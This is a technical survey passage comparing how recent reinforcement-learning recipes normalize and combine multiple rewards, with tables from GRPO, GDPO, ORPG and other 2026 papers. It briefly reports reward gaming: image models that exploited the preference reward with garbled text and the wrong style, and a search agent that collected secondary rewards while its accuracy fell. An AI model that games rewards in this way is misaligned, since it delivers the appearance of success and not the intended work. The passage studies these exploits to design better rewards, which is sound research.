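*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) independently compares GRPO and GDPO on Qwen3-4B, with three training runs per method. GDPO did slightly better when the rewards were for helpfulness and harmlessness. On mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens, GDPO was less accurate than GRPO and produced shorter answers on all five benchmarks. On AIME, its accuracy was 38.6%, compared with 42.2% for GRPO. Liu and colleagues also found that GDPO produced shorter answers, but they found it more accurate than GRPO. They trained for 500 steps instead of 100 and used groups of 16 instead of eight.

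Fang and colleagues' own method, ORPG, combines the rewards at a later stage. It computes a gradient for each reward, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises that reward fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, ORPG starts from their sum and turns it part of the way towards a more balanced direction, which weights each gradient in proportion to the square root of its magnitude. If one gradient is nine times as large as the other, the more balanced direction weights them three to one. If the gradients conflict, ORPG removes the part of each that opposes the other. For mathematics, it alters only the gradient of the answer-length reward, so that shortening answers can't work against correctness.

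The table also includes a simpler version that just adds the two gradients. Mathematical accuracy is averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mathematical accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 | 59.4% | 1,392 |
| Sum of separate gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 | 66.7% | 2,554 |

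Before training, the model's mathematical accuracy was 65.5% with 3,165 tokens per answer. The simpler version, which sums the gradients, preserved that accuracy, while GRPO and GDPO lost about five or six points. The way ORPG combines gradients therefore can't explain most of its lead in mathematics. The lead more likely comes from how ORPG and the simpler version both treat length. They compare the lengths of correct answers only with each other and ignore the length of wrong ones. Liu and colleagues' conditional reward had a similar benefit.

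For helpfulness and harmlessness, the simpler version measures each reward's scale once, on 512 prompts set aside from training. During training, it subtracts each reward's group mean and divides both rewards by one common number, so neither is divided by its own standard deviation for each prompt. It matched GDPO on helpfulness and did better on harmlessness. Like the fixed scales in the translation experiments, this result suggests that a developer can avoid the imbalance without letting the exchange rate vary from prompt to prompt. The evidence is indirect because the simpler version, unlike GDPO, also limits the size of each reward's update separately.

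ORPG's balancing step added a further 0.4 points of helpfulness and 0.2 of harmlessness, which is a large gain compared with the differences between the other methods. But ORPG still depends on the rewards' units, because doubling one reward's scores doubles the length of its gradient, and taking the square root offsets only part of that change. It therefore fails the unit test and needs the fixed scales that Fang and colleagues set before training.

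## How recent training recipes combine rewards

Published training recipes describe a combination of rewards that worked for the developers and report how the finished model performed. They show which methods are common and workable. Few developers also trained a comparison model that differed only in normalization, so most recipes can't show that the normalization helped. Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, is now common enough that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, presents it as a setting in the training library TRL.

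Five papers from 2026 show the range of methods. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a recipe for image generators, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes one for fiction and health advice. *OneTrans-GSR*, from ByteDance, describes a system that chooses and orders the items on a shopping page. *PackFlow* (Subramanian, Pan and colleagues) predicts how molecules pack into crystals, and *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues) trains language models to improve drug candidates.

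Some of these recipes use a gate, a condition that must hold before a reward counts. Others use a veto, which cancels a reward when a detector finds a fault, or a floor, the lowest value a score can take.

| Recipe | Rewards | Normalization and comparison set | Weights | Gate, veto or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* | Human preference; requested content present; unwanted content absent | z-scores over a batch of 48 prompts with 24 images each | 1 each | Gate on unwanted content; veto on preference |
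| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | Win rate on up to 13 criteria; optional bonuses for novelty and usefulness | Win rate among eight responses to a prompt, not rescaled; z-scores for the bonuses | 0.1 for each bonus | None |
| *OneTrans-GSR* | Predicted clicks, orders, sales value and repurchases; business preferences | Range scores over 32 pages for one request, then z-scores | Four tuned weights that sum to 1; 0.1 for business preferences | Floor of 0.0001 |
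| Subramanian and colleagues | Low energy; low forces | z-scores over structures for one crystal | λ and 1 − λ | Limit on the size of the total |
| Gao and colleagues | Three to five drug properties | Fixed threshold and margin for each property; one version adds z-scores over four molecules | Equal | None |

### Gates and a veto for images

In the image recipe, the preference reward is a Bradley-Terry model trained on about 5 million votes. Each of the other two rewards is the share of checklist questions that a vision-language model answers with "yes". The reward for avoiding unwanted content counts only when a classifier labels the prompt as strict, because other prompts leave room for legitimate additions, such as a figure or some flowers in an Impressionist picture of a country road.

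After a first round of training, the researchers examined 205 failures and found two common exploits: garbled text, and photographic images for prompts that asked for another style. They built detectors for both. When a detector finds an exploit, the veto removes the image's preference z-score if it is positive and keeps it if it is negative, while images without exploits get no bonus.

Standardizing over a whole batch makes this recipe fail the zero test, and the veto adds another dependence on prompt-dependent constants. Suppose an image with garbled text has a preference z-score of 1, and two clean images for the same prompt have 0.5 and 0. The veto lowers the faulty image's score to 0, which ties it with the worst image. If the model's constant for that prompt were lower and all three z-scores fell by 1.5, the faulty image would score −0.5 and the clean ones −1 and −1.5. The veto would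 then do nothing, and the faulty image would rank first on preference. Subtracting the prompt's mean afterwards, as the recipe does, doesn't fix this. Computing preference z-scores within each prompt would solve the problem.

The ablations test the gates and the veto but not the normalization. A language model compared each trained version's images with those of the original FLUX.2-dev. The trained model won 63.5% of the comparisons with the veto and 52.6% when the researchers replaced the veto with an added reward for passing the detectors. Limiting the unwanted-content reward to strict prompts raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%. These figures come from one training run per version, and the researchers picked the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts.

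In their earlier recipe, Ban and colleagues computed z-scores within each prompt. On the image generator FLUX.1-dev, this recipe raised faithfulness by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%, while training on either reward alone made the other worse. The newer recipe beat a reimplementation of the earlier one, with win rates of 64.2% and 58.9%. But the newer recipe also has an extra reward, so the result doesn't establish whether it is better to normalize across a batch or within a single prompt.

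### Small bonuses added to a win rate

*Rubric Curriculum RL* uses a frozen copy of the starting model as its judge. For each criterion, the judge compares every pair of the eight responses to a prompt, and a response's reward is the share of the others it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds more at regular intervals. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest.

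The win rate is a Borda count divided by seven, so it passes the order test if the judge's verdicts follow from underlying scores. The bonuses are z-scores, apparently computed over the eight responses to one prompt, so their original units don't matter either. But the weight of 0.1 has a stable meaning only because the main reward has a known scale. If a developer replaced the win rate with a raw Bradley-Terry score, the main reward's arbitrary unit would determine how much the bonuses counted.

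Even with win rates, the bonuses' influence can change during training. When the judge ranks eight responses strictly on one criterion, the win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33, and a bonus's standard deviation is 31% of the main reward's. With all 13 criteria, the main reward's standard deviation would fall to 0.17 if the criteria were uncorrelated. The bonus's standard deviation would then be 59% of the main reward's, even with the same weight of 0.1.

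The paper's main results come from the version without bonuses. On FictionBench, that version's stories beat the starting model's in 73.9% of comparisons. Adding the novelty bonus lowered this to 60.0%, and adding both bonuses lowered it to 66.0%. On another writing benchmark, either change raised the score from 80.9 to about 82.

Another ablation replaced pairwise comparisons with absolute rubric scores, which reduced the FictionBench win rate to 55.7%. The change made much less difference on health questions, where the improvement over the starting model fell from 14.6% to 13.4%. The researchers suggest that absolute scores are more reliable there because health criteria are easier to check. This ablation changes the question the judge answers as well as the scale of the reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using ranks.

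### A geometric mean with a floor

The ByteDance system generates 32 versions of a page for each request. Reward models predict clicks, orders, sales value and repurchases for each version, and the system rescales each prediction to range from 0 to 1 across the 32 versions. It then raises any score below 0.0001 to 0.0001 and combines each version's scores with a weighted geometric mean. Without this floor, a version that came last on any one prediction would get a combined score of zero.

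The range scores remove each prediction's zero and unit before the floor applies, so the combination passes the unit test. But the floor determines how much the lowest score on any one reward reduces the combined score. Without E in the running example, A has the lowest score on reward 2 and C has the lowest on reward 1. With equal weights and a floor of 0.0001, B wins with 0.25, while A and C tie for last at 0.01, behind D. With a floor of 0.1, A and C tie for first at 0.32, ahead of B at 0.30.

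The paper compares this method with GRPO and GDPO, using the same policy architecture and reward models. The table lists predicted gains over the pages the existing system had shown users.

| Method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 7.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| GDPO | 14.9% | 25.2% | 10.5% |

The geometric mean did best on orders and sales value, and GDPO did best on clicks. However, these gains were measured by the reward models' own scores, which can be misleading. A policy trained with a single reward model had a higher predicted gain in sales value than one trained with an ensemble (33.7% against 28.7%), but when ByteDance tested both on real users, the single-model policy raised sales per user by 1.41% and the ensemble policy by 2.63%. No live test compared the geometric mean with the other methods.

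The business reward provides a more direct test of normalization. When the researchers added it to the geometric mean before standardizing, 3.97% of pages broke the rules on mixing content types, compared with 3.08% when they standardized the two rewards separately. Dropping the business reward and instead steering the choice of items during generation reduced this to 0.11%. Developers who can enforce a requirement this way don't need to decide how heavily to weight it against the other rewards.

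ByteDance lists the weight of 0.1 and the number of pages among its hyperparameters but omits the four weights in the geometric mean, so readers can't reproduce the trade-off from what it discloses.

### Energies, forces and drug properties

For crystals, the units of the rewards are plainly conventional. Expressing forces per nanometre instead of per ångström multiplies them by ten and leaves energies unchanged. Energies also grow with the size of the molecule, so they are hard to compare between crystals. Subramanian and colleagues avoid both problems by computing z-scores within each crystal:

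advantage = λ · (z-score for low energy) + (1 − λ) · (z-score for low forces).

This passes the unit test, and so does the limit on the total's size, because the limit applies to standardized numbers. Training reduced the share of structures with overlapping atoms from 2.53% to between 1.53% and 1.71%, depending on λ, but raised the average error in density from 4.69% to between 5.21% and 5.91%. Subramanian and colleagues say that mixing raw rewards would require hand-tuned factors, but they don't report results from a model trained that way.

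Gao and colleagues set the scale with fixed thresholds instead. A property that needs improvement gets the score σ(α · (v − T)), where v is its value, T is the threshold and α is inversely proportional to a chosen margin. If α is 5 divided by the margin and the threshold is one margin above the starting value, a molecule with no improvement scores 0.007, one that reaches the threshold scores 0.5, and one that improves by twice the margin scores 0.993. Changing a property's unit changes its threshold and margin too, so the score stays the same. The thresholds and margins work like calibration responses, so choosing them sets the exchange rate between properties.

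Their ablation tests the scaling separately from the combining rule. The table gives the share of molecules that improved in the required properties without getting worse in the others, which was 33.7% before this training.

| Version | Normalized after combining (GRPO) | Normalized separately (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean (GRPO) or smooth minimum (GDPO) | 39.7% | 37.3% |
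| The same, with threshold scores | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Separate normalization with an ordinary average did worst. It removes differences in scale, but a large gain on one property can still offset a loss on another, which the success measure doesn't allow. In this task, the combining rule mattered more than whether normalization came before or after it.

### Putting success first

Many recipes give secondary rewards only to responses that succeed at the main task, as Liu and colleagues did with their length reward. In *CONCUR* (2026), every reward ranges from 0 to 1, and each task has a primary reward, such as correctness in mathematics or the share of tests passed in coding. The primary reward gates a reward for short answers and, in writing tasks, a reward model's score.

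*What Broke & Why* (2026) draws a stronger lesson from ablations on a search agent. With a plain sum, the agent collected the secondary rewards while its accuracy fell. The only fix that worked was a gate that gave those rewards only for correct answers. The book advises against separate z-scores because they give correctness no more weight than a minor reward such as avoiding redundancy. This objection applies to equal weights, which a developer can change after normalizing, but the gate also withholds secondary rewards in groups where every answer is wrong.

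A gate can interfere with normalization if it assigns a penalty before the rewards are normalized. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) train a model to turn digital recordings of notes into music code. They reward faithfulness to the notes and readability of the code, and use GDPO to normalize the two rewards separately. If the code fails to run, they set both rewards to the same negative number before normalizing.

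Suppose seven of eight programs run and average 0.6 on both rewards, with standard deviations of 0.1 for faithfulness and 0.2 for readability. Normalizing over these seven would make a point of faithfulness count twice as much as a point of readability. If the eighth program fails and gets −1 on both rewards, the standard deviations rise to 0.54 and 0.56, so a point of either counts almost the same, as it would without normalization. Developers can avoid this by computing the mean and standard deviation only over programs that run and penalizing failures separately.

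*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies a long response's reward by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of subtracting a length penalty. The penalty then doesn't depend on the reward's unit, but it does depend on where zero lies. Halving a score of 4 lowers it to 2, but halving a score of −4 raises it to −2. A developer who uses this method with a Bradley-Terry reward must therefore choose a zero point first.

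### Scales set by designers or fitted to preferences

Other recipes skip normalization because the rewards already have a chosen scale. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) trains a model to use tools and rewards it for the share of required criteria it meets, c. If the model causes an unrequested side effect, its reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25, which is never above zero. A response that meets every criterion but causes such a side effect therefore scores zero, the same as one that meets none and causes no side effects. In a separate run on following constraints, long responses that score no better than their group's average lose up to 0.25. Training subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, so these amounts keep their intended proportions. These rewards would fail the unit test, but a reader can still judge whether a penalty of 0.25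 is reasonable because the unit is a share of the criteria.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) adds five rewards for tool use with weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1. It used the same weights for four models from the Qwen and Granite families, although the learning rate had to change. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, a judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4. The recipe divides the marks by 4, takes an average weighted by importance, and gives the result more weight than the rewards for format, citations and tool use. Averaging the marks assumes that the judge's step from 0 to 1 is equal to its step from 3 to 4.

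NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a mixture of the two approaches. The main reward comes from a model that compares pairs of responses. The developers add bonuses for short reasoning and short answers, based on lengths normalized within the group, but only high-quality responses can earn them. The developers also centre the length adjustments on zero, which doesn't affect the ranking. Two coefficients set the strength of the adjustments, but the main reward keeps the comparison model's own scale. A reader would therefore need both coefficients and the typical spread of the main reward to work out how much quality the training gives up for brevity.

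Some normalization balances datasets rather than rewards. *ReCal* (2026), which trains a system to send each question to a suitable language model, standardizes advantages within each dataset so that datasets with large rewards don't dominate training. It does this after combining the rewards, so it can't correct a mismatch between their units.

*ReWorld* (2026) fits the scales to preference data. Its reward model for robot videos has four outputs, including one for physical realism and one for task completion. If each output were trained separately, one could have scores from 0.1 to 0.2 and another scores from 1 to 5, and the paper calls a simple sum of such scores meaningless. It therefore also trains the weighted total with a Bradley-Terry loss, using the same weights as in later training. This loss adjusts the outputs' scales so that the total predicts which video people prefer. People's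 overall preferences can therefore determine how much a point on one output counts relative to a point on another, which normalization would otherwise have to assume.
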